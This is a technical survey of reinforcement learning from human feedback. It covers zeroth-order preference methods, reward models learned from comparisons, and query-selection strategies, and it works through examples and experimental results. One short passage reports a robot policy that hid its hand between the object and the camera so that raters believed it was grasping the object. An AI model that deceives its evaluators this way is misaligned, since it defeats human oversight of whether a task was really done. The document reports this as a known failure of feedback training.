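Suppose a policy has two parameters, set to (1, 2), and the program draws v = (0.6, 0.8) with μ = 0.1. The altered policy is then (1.06, 2.08). A group of 100 raters compares three pairs of trajectories, and the altered policy gets 60%, 45% and 55% of the votes. These shares convert to differences of 0.405, −0.201 and 0.201, which average 0.135. Multiplying by d/μ = 20 gives 2.70, so the estimated gradient is 2.70 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.62, 2.16). With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters become (1.016, 2.022). A losing copy is just as useful as a winning one, because a negative average would move the parameters in the opposite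 direction.

The program has to convert each pair's vote share into a difference before averaging. Suppose the altered policy is better by 3 in one pair and worse by 1 in another, for an average of 1. The vote shares will be about 95% and 27%. Averaging the shares first gives 61%, which converts to only 0.45. ZPG therefore needs a whole panel for every pair, so that it can convert each one separately. A unanimous vote would convert to an infinite difference, so the program limits the shares, to between 0.1% and 99.9% in the experiments.

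*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same loop, but raters compare the two trajectories and also judge whether a single trajectory is harmless. The program uses the harmlessness judgments to adjust how heavily it weighs safety against quality.

### What more updates, pairs and votes each buy

Zhang and Ying prove a bound on how close ZPG comes to a point where the gradient is zero and small changes no longer help. For trajectories of H steps and T updates, the average squared length of the gradient is, apart from constants, at most

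H·d / T + d²·√(log M) / √M + H·d·√d / √N

The first term comes from moving in random directions, and doubling the number of updates halves it. The middle term comes from misjudging the vote shares, and halving it takes roughly four times as many votes per pair. The last term comes from luck in the trajectories, and halving it takes four times as many pairs.

More pairs cannot make up for too few votes per pair, because the conversion from vote shares to differences is nonlinear. With one vote per pair, every share is 0 or 100%, and the cap turns each into a difference of −6.9 or 6.9. A true difference of 1 would then be estimated as 3.2 on average, and a true difference of 3 as 6.3, however many pairs the raters saw.

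The factor d/μ magnifies all of these errors. In the two-parameter example, an error of 0.05 in the average difference becomes an error of 1 in the slope, and would become an error of 10 if μ were 0.01. Ordinary zeroth-order methods use a tiny μ to get an accurate slope, but ZPG needs a larger one so that its altered copies differ enough for raters to notice.

Under the bound, halving the final error takes twice as many updates, four times as many pairs per update and four times as many votes per pair, or 32 times as many judgements. The number of rounds only doubles, because each round includes 16 times as many judgements. The total number of judgements also grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, which would make the method impractical for a neural network if the bound were tight. Experiments on simulated robots suggest that it is far from tight. The bound guarantees only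 local progress.

### A grid with unreliable moves

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a five-by-five grid in which about half the squares carry a random reward or penalty. The agent starts in the centre and makes 20 moves, each of which has a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy has 100 parameters, one for each of the four moves on each of the 25 squares. At every update, 1,000 simulated raters each judged the same 1,000 pairs of trajectories, so the full run of 1,000 updates took a billion judgements.

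They also tested a block version, ZBCPG, which alters only some of the parameters at each update, here those for the four moves on five of the squares. Each chosen parameter goes up or down by the same amount. The raters followed either the Bradley-Terry model or a Weibull model, in which they spot the better trajectory more easily if they see it first. ZPG and ZBCPG used the correct link function each time, while the other methods always assumed Bradley-Terry.

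| Method | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 raters | Weibull, 1,000 raters | Weibull, smaller panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model plus PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

The figures are the average total reward of the final policy, with margins of about 0.09. These margins come from repeated tests of the finished policies, so they don't include differences between training runs. ZBCPG scored 1.90 with the full panel and 2.16 with the smaller one. Fewer votes should not help, so training runs can probably differ by about a quarter of a point by chance. ZPG's lead of 0.14 over the reward model in the first column is therefore weak evidence by itself. ZPG and ZBCPG both beat the reward model in all three columns, which is more convincing, though the wrong link function put the reward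 model at a disadvantage in two of them.

The reward model learned from 500,000 pairs, all produced by the untrained policy. The whole panel judged every pair in a single round, for a total of 500 million judgements. PPO then trained the policy without further judgements. ZPG scored 0.14 points higher but needed twice as many judgements and 1,000 rounds.

Random moves are a particular problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to make preferred trajectories more likely than they are under a reference policy. Its formula attributes the whole difference in quality between two trajectories to the agent's chosen actions. This works for a language model, where the chosen word fully determines the next text. On the grid, however, an agent may choose "up" but slip down onto a valuable square. If its trajectory is preferred as a result, DPO gives "up" some of the credit.

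However, random moves cannot explain most of DPO's score, because online DPO uses the same formula on the same grid and still reached 1.71. The difference is that online DPO replaces the reference policy with the current policy at each update, while DPO keeps the original. Zhang and Ying mention the fixed reference as a second cause, and it appears to account for nearly all of the gap.

No people took part in these experiments. If a person needed four seconds per pair, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' raters, each member of the panel would spend 67 minutes on every update and about 1,100 hours on the whole run. Much of that effort may be unnecessary, because the final policies were about as good with the smaller panel. That panel's size is given as 100 raters in the text and 200 in a caption. Scores swung more during training with the smaller panel, which Zhang and Ying attribute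 partly to the lack of a limit on how far the policy moves in one update.

### Splitting one panel among several agents

ZBCPG suits parallel work because several agents can test different blocks of parameters at once. Zhang and Ying ran it with one, five and 25 blocks. With five blocks, each agent altered 20 parameters, collected as many trajectories as the single agent had, and showed them to 200 of the 1,000 raters. With 25 blocks, each agent altered the four parameters of one square and had 40 raters. The total number of judgements per update stayed the same, but the number of trajectories rose five-fold and 25-fold.

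More blocks meant faster learning but a worse final policy. When opinion is evenly split, a vote share is typically off by 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 raters, 3.5 points with 200, and 7.9 points with 40. Averaging over more pairs does not remove the bias this error causes, as the conversion formula shows.

Panel size may be only part of the explanation, since a single agent lost little when its panel shrank to 100 or 200 raters. An agent that alters the moves on one square changes the behaviour only in trajectories that visit that square, so the difference it has to detect is probably smaller, and 40 raters may be too few to measure it. A designer could divide the pairs instead of the raters, so that all 1,000 raters judge 200 pairs from each of five agents. This would keep the vote shares accurate, but random variation in the trajectories would cause more error.

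### Counting votes without a link function

ZPG requires the link function to convert votes into differences, and nobody knows a real person's exact link function. Sign-SZPO, the method in Zhang and Ying's 2025 paper, uses only which policy got more votes. The parameters move to θ + αv if the altered policy wins and to θ − αv if it loses, whatever the margin. This still works on average because if a small step along v raises the policy's value, then v points at least partly in the direction that increases value fastest.

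The main tests used two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, a running figure with two legs, and Hopper, which has one. The policies were neural networks with about 6,000 parameters, first trained to imitate 30 expert trajectories. Every method assumed Bradley-Terry raters except Sign-SZPO and the evolution strategy, which need no link function. Half of the tests used raters with a linear link function instead. Each score is an average over 50 training runs.

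| Method | HalfCheetah, Bradley-Terry | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, Bradley-Terry | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model plus PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong link function, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moves in the right direction in this case, but by the wrong amount. With the correct link function, the size of the win is useful information, and ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO.

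These runs used far fewer judgements than the grid experiment, though they still took 1,000 rounds. Each update used one pair of trajectories and 101 raters, so 1,000 updates took 101,000 judgements. That is about a ten-thousandth of the grid's total, for 60 times as many parameters. The simulated robots move almost predictably, so a single pair gives a fair comparison. The program also fed each step into AdamW, an optimiser that combines recent directions, so earlier answers still influenced later updates.

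The reward model's very low scores are weaker evidence about reward models in general, because this one learned only from the starting policy's behaviour. PPO then raised the predicted reward while the robot did worse than at the start. Further training on comparisons of newer behaviour might have corrected such errors.

On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Zhang and Ying varied the number of pairs per update from one to 64. With more pairs, the policy improved faster over 200 updates. But 64 pairs per update also require 64 times as many judgements as one, so this test shows that more pairs reduce the number of rounds needed, but not whether the faster improvement justifies the extra judgements.

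Counting votes brings back the problem from BSAD, in which a policy that is better on average loses most comparisons. Zhang and Ying give an example with a safe policy that always earns 1. The alternative has a 25% chance of earning 2, a 15% chance of earning 5 and a 60% chance of earning nothing. It averages 1.25 but beats the safe policy only 40% of the time. Adding raters would only make Sign-SZPO more likely to choose the safe policy, which is worse on average. If the rater compares the averages of four runs from each policy, the alternative wins 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

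In this example, the risky policy has to be worth at least 1.375 before it wins most single comparisons. Zhang and Ying use "distinguishability" for the gap that raters need to identify the better policy reliably. This gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is zero for a linear link function, because each vote then reflects the difference in exact proportion to its size. A designer cannot enlarge the batches indefinitely, because people may struggle to average many trajectories in their heads.

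### A block and a panel for each agent

Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026) combined vote counting with parameter blocks in *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, Par-S²ZPO, is for groups of small devices that train one policy together but cannot store or send large gradients. Each of K agents gets its own block and, unlike in the grid experiment, its own full panel.

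At each update, a central server draws +1 or −1 for every parameter. Each agent alters only its own block of parameters in these directions, runs the altered and current policies, and asks its panel which it prefers. The agent sends back one bit indicating whether to keep or reverse the directions for its block. Suppose six parameters have the directions (+, −, +, +, −, −), and three agents have two parameters each. If the first and third panels prefer the altered policy and the second does not, the policy moves by (+, −, −, −, −, −) times the learning rate. The three agents can choose among eight combinations of directions, while one agent working alone could choose only between the original six directions and their opposites.

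*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents with separate policies, such as the traffic lights in a city. All of the agents alter their policies at once, and raters judge each agent on a short stretch of its own and its neighbours' behaviour. One pair of runs can therefore provide feedback for every agent. However, raters must judge each neighbourhood separately, and a bad change at one junction can make a good change at a neighbouring junction look bad.

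Wang and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns the cost of using more agents. In each update, every agent collects N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch. Over T updates, the total number of trajectories is B = 2NDKT. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average length of the gradient is at most

√d × ( √(2NDH / B) + √ε + √ν )

Here ε is the distinguishability for batches of D trajectories, and ν is the error from counting only N votes. K does not appear in the formula, so for the same total number of trajectories, 15 agents have the same guarantee as one agent, even though they make only a fifteenth as many updates.

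This result assumes that the gradient is spread evenly over the blocks. The proof first bounds the sum of the blocks' gradient lengths, which can be anywhere from one to √K times the length of the whole gradient. If two blocks have gradients of length 3 and 4, the whole gradient has length 5 and the sum is 7, close to the maximum of 5√2, or about 7.07. If one block's gradient has length 5 and the other's has length 0, the sum is only 5. The second agent's trajectories then provide no information, because changes to its block make no difference. In the worst case, the bound grows by a factor of √K, which is nearly 4 for 15 agents.

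Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the program redraws the blocks at random for every update. But their algorithm as written fixes the blocks at the start, and they suggest giving each agent whole layers of a network. Layers can differ greatly in how much they affect behaviour, so the guarantee is weaker when the blocks are whole layers.

The formula also describes the trade-off between the number of trajectories per judgement and the number of updates. With B fixed, increasing the batch size from one to four quarters the number of updates, which doubles the first term. It also reduces the second term by about 29% if the distinguishability shrinks at the guaranteed rate. Wang and colleagues looked at how far the scores of altered and unaltered policies overlapped on four simulated robots. On Hopper and on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, single trajectories already separated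 the two policies, so larger batches would have wasted updates. On HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2D, the scores overlapped heavily, and the researchers used batches of four.

### Fifteen agents or one

The experiments started from policies already trained with PPO. Every agent had a panel of 100 simulated raters and showed it one pair of batches per update. A single agent made 150 updates, or 30 on Hopper, and the researchers reduced the number of updates in proportion to K. The table gives the average final scores over 20 runs.

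| Robot | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,395 ± 28 | 4,399 ± 32 | 4,422 ± 25 | 4,425 ± 29 |
| Hopper | 2,625 ± 79 | 2,658 ± 76 | 2,595 ± 103 | 2,583 ± 85 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 ± 1.7 | 94.6 ± 2.0 | 92.6 ± 1.3 | 91.8 ± 1.4 |
| Walker2D | 2,434 ± 55 | 2,649 ± 42 | 2,553 ± 60 | 2,651 ± 51 |

On Walker2D, five agents scored 215 points more than one, which doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that performance is the same for every K after allowing for the standard deviations. If the margins are standard deviations across 20 runs, as the text describes them, the gap is about 14 times the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages. If they are standard errors, which the paper reports in another comparison, the gap is still about three times the uncertainty. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain it. More agents seem to have helped on Walker2D,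 and this is consistent with the theory, because an upper bound that doesn't depend on K doesn't imply equal results.

The similar scores on the other robots are harder to interpret. Fifteen agents made ten updates on HalfCheetah and Swimmer and only two on Hopper. The table omits the pretrained policies' scores, so similar results could mean either that every arrangement learned equally well or that none learned much.

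The experiments also include a vote that is not in the theory. After the agents' votes, another panel of 100 compares the updated policy with the current one, and the server keeps the update only if this panel prefers it. After three rejections in a row, the program halves the learning rate and the size of the alterations. The extra vote is useful because each agent tests its block separately, and changes that help individually can interfere when combined. But this vote has to wait for the others, so each update takes two rounds.

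The extra vote makes the comparison between different values of K less even than it appears. On Walker2D, every arrangement used 1,200 trajectories for the agents' votes. If the final panel watches a new batch from each policy, its votes add another 1,200 trajectories for a single agent, 240 for five agents and 80 for 15. The larger groups, which did at least as well, would therefore have used considerably fewer trajectories in total.

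With five agents, Par-S²ZPO also beat a standard federated method on all four robots. In that method, each agent alters the whole network and the server averages the agents' preferred directions. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the 32 combinations that five blocks allow. But averaging five directions, each kept or reversed, also allows 32 combinations, so the number of combinations cannot fully explain the advantage. The standard method may have done worse simply because it took smaller steps, since an average of unrelated directions is shorter than any one of them.

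In the grid experiment, five agents shared 1,000 raters. Here, each agent has its own panel of 100, so 15 agents have 1,500 raters. On Walker2D, each rater judges 150 pairs of batches when there is one agent and ten when there are 15, so the agents' panels cast 15,000 votes in both cases. Including the checks, the single agent needs 300 rounds and the group of 15 needs 20.

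## The 2017 experiments that learned a reward model from comparisons

Zhang and Ying's methods need new votes for every update, so the policy stops learning whenever the raters stop answering. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks on far more experience than anyone could judge. Each of their Atari runs lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second. They thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude, so they used a reward model to score every step. For each game, raters compared 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips, which add up to about five hours of play, or 0.6% of the total.

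### Acting, asking and fitting at the same time

The policy trains while one program sends pairs of short clips to a rater and another fits the reward model to the answers. None of the three waits for the others. For each pair, the rater chooses the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers. Wilson's simulated rater compared trajectories that started from the same situation, but these clips usually start from different ones. The instructions therefore told raters to judge only what happens in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into its starting situation.

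Short clips make better use of a rater's time than whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's earlier experiments with whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. Clips can be too short, though, because raters need a moment to understand the situation. Above a certain clip length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

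The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and a clip's quality is the sum of these predictions. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two sums into a probability P that the rater prefers clip A. The fitting program then minimises

loss = −sum over all comparisons of [ μ × ln P + (1 − μ) × ln(1 − P) ]

Here μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, so that P is 0.73. Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A tie adds 0.81, which the model could reduce to 0.69 by predicting equal sums. A single answer doesn't show which moment in a clip made it better, but the model can learn this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others.

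The system fits three reward models, each to a different random sample of the answers, and uses their average as the policy's reward. This group of models, called an ensemble, also selects the queries. The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each model predict the winner, and sends the rater the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 50%, they rate the clips as about equally good, and the pair ranks last because the predictions don't vary.

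### Answering while the policy trains

The method starts with a large round of comparisons between clips from an untrained policy. This round makes up a quarter of all comparisons on the simulated robots and the first 500 on Atari. After that, the program requests comparisons at a falling rate, which on Atari is roughly proportional to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of steps so far in millions. The rate halves by 5 million steps and drops to a tenth by 45 million, so nearly half of the later queries come in the first fifth of training. This schedule gives the reward model a good start but leaves some queries for behaviour that appears only later. On Atari, the reward model learns only from the latest 3,000 answers, so that answers about new behaviour have enough influence.

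After the opening round, the feedback doesn't divide into clear rounds, because each query depends on many earlier answers but can be sent before the latest one arrives. An Atari run took about a day and the rating about five hours, so pausing for every answer would have lengthened the run by only a fifth if a rater had always been available. But the contractors worked in booked sessions, so training that waited for their answers would also have stopped between sessions. Occasionally the raters had to wait because the server had run out of clips.

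The drawback is that people answer at uneven rates. A rater who answers hundreds of queries in one sitting judges mostly one stage of the agent's training. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is one reason human answers were less useful than simulated ones on some games. They also attribute uneven progress on Hopper to a contractor who didn't follow the schedule.

At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. Reducing the number of answers further would therefore have saved little money, although it would save more if raters had to be experts or wear an exoskeleton.

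### What people taught the agents

| Task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robots | 700 |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 |

On the robots, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The researchers also used a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were better. The instructions for Ant asked people to prefer clips in which the robot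 stood upright, which turned out to help.

The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on simulated answers matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on Pong and BeamRider with only 3,300 comparisons, but never did so on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, the agent failed to pass the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the agent did better with human answers than with the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, but the raters gave it credit for getting closer. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences between the human and simulated results may be due to chance.

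Because the reward model supplied the rewards during training, the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Raters could judge only what they saw, so a policy could mislead them. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if the robot was holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

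### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time and retrained the agents with simulated answers. The most revealing change was asking all the queries at the start of training, which made the agents perform poorly. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. An untrained player probably loses many more points than it wins, so its clips contain few examples of winning one. The Atari agents in this test had 5,000 answers instead of 5,500, but that difference is probably too small to explain the result.

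This is strong evidence for spreading the queries over training. It is weaker evidence that each query must depend on earlier answers, because the change both put all the queries in one round and limited them to the behaviour of a bad policy. A single round covering a wide range of good and bad play might have worked much better. The reward model that Zhang and Ying used for comparison had the same limitation.

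In another test, the program picked queries at random instead of by disagreement, but still made them throughout training. This worked better on some tasks, so the timing of the queries seems to have mattered more than how the program selected them. Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose queries by how much each answer was expected to help. A version with one reward model instead of three also had to use random queries, so its results don't isolate the effect of the ensemble.

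The researchers also replaced comparisons with scores. The simulated rater reported each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robots, this worked much worse than comparisons, although an exact score contains more information. This is probably because rewards vary greatly in size and are therefore hard to predict accurately, while a comparison requires only the right order. On Atari, where the program had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither form was consistently better. Human scores would probably have done worse than these exact ones, because people find it much harder to score clips consistently than to compare them. Both versions collected feedback throughout training, so this test shows the effect of the query's form, not its timing.

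On the robots, comparing single moments was also much less useful than comparing clips, and would have taken many more comparisons to match the results. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of video.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Choosing queries by disagreement is meant to improve the reward model as a whole. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can waste answers, because a policy benefits from accurate rewards only in the situations it reaches. The problem arises in methods such as PEBBLE, which store old trajectories and train on them repeatedly. The agent then needs less new experience, but if the program also picks clips from the store, raters may judge behaviour that the agent has already abandoned.

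In the first example, a point has to cross a square to reach a goal, and the program can ask for up to eight comparisons, one at a time. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement tended to come from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when the program chose clips from the latest trajectories instead.

A short derivation explains why. Let ε be the average error of the reward model over the situations that the current policy visits, and α the error that the learning algorithm adds when it estimates long-term value. The average error in the policy's estimated value is then at most

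ε / (1 − γ) + α

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to a total error of 1. Errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the formula. But the formula covers only the current policy, so it does not show whether a much better policy would go somewhere else.

Hu and colleagues call their remedy QPA, for query-policy alignment. It picks clips at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and draws half of the policy's training data from those trajectories. It also cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each pair the rater has judged and assumes the rater's answer holds for all of them. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a version of PEBBLE that adds the reward model's high-confidence predictions to the raters' answers. PEBBLE and SURF choose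 queries by disagreement. The figures are average scores (success rates for the drawer) over five runs with a simulated rater.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
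| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods on every task. On the walker, it scored higher with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. This improvement required no extra rounds, because all three methods used batches of ten queries on the walker. The evidence is weaker on some other tasks, such as the drawer task, where the standard deviations are about 40 percentage points and a lead of seven points over five runs could easily be chance.

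Further tests suggest that much of the improvement comes from using recent clips. Adding only this change to PEBBLE improved it considerably on three tasks, and drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the full store instead made QPA worse. QPA also did better than PEBBLE in a small test with 100 answers from two of the researchers. The simulated cheetah trained on those answers ran more naturally than one trained on its speed alone, which sometimes rolled over.

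Hu and colleagues note that methods that train only on fresh trajectories, as the 2017 system did, do not have this problem. So the problem cannot explain why choosing by disagreement sometimes hurt in 2017. Another possible explanation, offered in *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025), is that the models in an ensemble end up too similar for their disagreement to measure uncertainty well. When Driss and colleagues trained several agents, each on its own reward model from an ensemble, the agents behaved much alike and did about as well as QPA, which uses a single reward model.

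Asking only about current behaviour can leave an agent stuck. In one navigation task, the first four answers favoured the wrong corner. QPA was still stuck there after 20 answers because its agent never produced a clip of anything better. PB² escaped from the corner. It trains three agents and rewards two of them for behaving differently, as long as their predicted reward stays close to that of the third. On the walker, PB² was about as good as QPA when the simulated rater made no mistakes. When the rater answered at random whenever two clips were within 10% of each other, PB² scored about 750 and QPA about 400. Clips from different agents are easier to tell apart, so fewer answers were random.

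Another approach is to seek informative behaviour deliberately. In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans each action to reach situations where the predicted reward is high or the models' predictions are uncertain. It then uses the same two criteria to pick clips from its whole store. In most of the simulated robot-arm tasks, it began to succeed earlier in training than the comparison methods.

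### Asking only what separates good policies

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) start from the decision that the reward model has to support. In their example, a robot collects food for a person in a small grid and can make only four moves. It does not know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for ratings. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

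The method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws reward functions from this distribution and trains a policy for each, which gives a small set of policies that might be the best. It then picks the two whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks the query that should reduce this uncertainty most. The query may be a rating or a comparison.

Suppose one policy collects the cherry and the apple, and the other the cherry and the corn. The difference in value is

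(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn

If the uncertainty about each food has a variance of 1, the difference between apple and corn has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the cherry leaves that variance at 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. If the robot could ask for a comparison between apple and corn, one reliable answer would be enough to tell which is preferred.

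Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated rater scored 20 clips. The table gives the regret of the final policy, defined here as how much less value it achieved than a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the program chose its 20 queries | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward overall | 13.3 | 17.2 |
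| IDRL, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries to learn as much as possible about the reward overall worked no better than choosing them at random. In the smaller test environments, IDRL's reward model was often less accurate when measured over all situations, yet it led to better policies. Errors in the reward model do no harm if they don't change which policy is best.

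These results are better evidence for sequential choice than the 2017 test with all queries at the start. All the clips came from one fixed exploration policy that moved along the whole corridor, so every method chose from the same kind of behaviour. Random queries could have gone to raters in a single round, whereas IDRL needed 20. Its queries first covered clips near the start, then places further along as the candidate policies learned to move. With frequent updates, IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. A person giving only 20 ratings would therefore wait a long time between queries.

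The advantage was less consistent with neural reward models. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average. It was clearly better on Hopper, similar to the other rules on Walker, and worse than random queries on HalfCheetah. It also took about four times as long to run. While setting up these experiments, the researchers split randomly chosen comparisons on HalfCheetah into different numbers of batches, and got the best results with 1,000 batches, or about one comparison each after the opening set. Because the comparisons were chosen at random, this benefit probably came from judging newer behaviour and updating the reward model more often.

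A reward model that captures only the differences between the best policies in one environment may work poorly in another. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing queries that help across a range of environments. Their small-scale version also picks one query at a time, whereas Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the statistical theory of experimental design to select a batch of informative comparisons.

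### Estimating uncertainty in the last layer

Query selection needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. The Gaussian processes used to tune exoskeletons provide one, but they become slow as answers accumulate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* estimates uncertainty for neural reward models with little extra computation. The method fits the network as usual, then treats only the last layer's weights, about 512 in total, as uncertain. The curvature of the loss around the fitted weights determines how uncertain they are. If a small change in a weight greatly increases the loss, the answers leave little uncertainty about that weight.

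To build a query, the program draws one plausible set of last-layer weights and picks the candidate that scores highest under them. It then chooses a rival by favouring strong candidates, to refine the ranking near the top, by favouring the candidate whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or by a mixture of both.

The clearest gains come from a test function with a long curved valley, where the goal is to find the lowest point from comparisons alone. With two parameters, the new method's final error was 44% lower than that of preferential Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. With five, it reached the Gaussian process's final error with 200 fewer queries. With ten, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the new method completed all 4,000. Both methods had a ten-hour limit, and in the two-parameter test the Gaussian process completed only about 850 queries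 in that time, so part of the new method's advantage there came from faster computing.

The researchers also trained a reward model for a small language model with 70 million parameters, using comparisons made by another reward model instead of a person. After 1,400 comparisons, the new reward model correctly predicted 59.7% of unseen comparisons, against 56.1% when the program chose pairs at random and 50% for guessing. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Some of that gap is probably noise, because each figure comes from a single run and random choice did worse than it had with fewer comparisons. The reward model was updated after every 200 comparisons, so the first test took only seven rounds.

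The experiment measured the reward model's accuracy but not the language model's responses. In Lindner's smaller tests, the most accurate reward model often did not lead to the best policy, so a gain of a few percentage points in accuracy might not produce better responses.

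## Asking robot users in batches

A program can take longer to choose a query than a person needs to answer it. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) timed a method that computes the most informative comparison after every answer. It took 79 to 189 seconds per comparison on five simulated tasks. They proposed choosing ten comparisons at a time, so that the user waits once for every ten answers and several people can answer at the same time.

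### Measuring the information in one answer

The reward model here is a weighted sum. An engineer chooses a few features of a trajectory, and the program learns how much the user cares about each one. For a simulated car, the features are its distance from the nearest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. If φ(A) lists the features of trajectory A and w lists the weights, then

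quality of A = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + w₃φ₃(A) + …

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a user prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference in their features, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). Two comparisons with nearly the same ψ therefore provide nearly the same information, even if the clips look different.

As with Wilson's expected belief change, the program scores each candidate query by how much its answer should change a probability distribution, here over the weights. In 2018 the score was "volume removal", the amount of probability that even the less helpful answer would eliminate. This favours comparisons for which the program calculates that both answers are equally likely, including comparisons of identical clips, where the answer gives no information. In their paper on *APReL*, a software library for these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) report that volume removal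 often pairs very similar trajectories.

Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used mutual information instead:

information = H(w) − average of H(w | answer)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible and they are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. A user with the first set would choose A 90% of the time, and a user with the second would choose it 10% of the time. After either answer, one set has a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The query therefore gives 0.53 bits of information, and no single comparison can give more than one bit. If both users would choose A half the time, the query gives no information, yet volume removal scores the two queries equally.

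### Three queries, two of them almost the same

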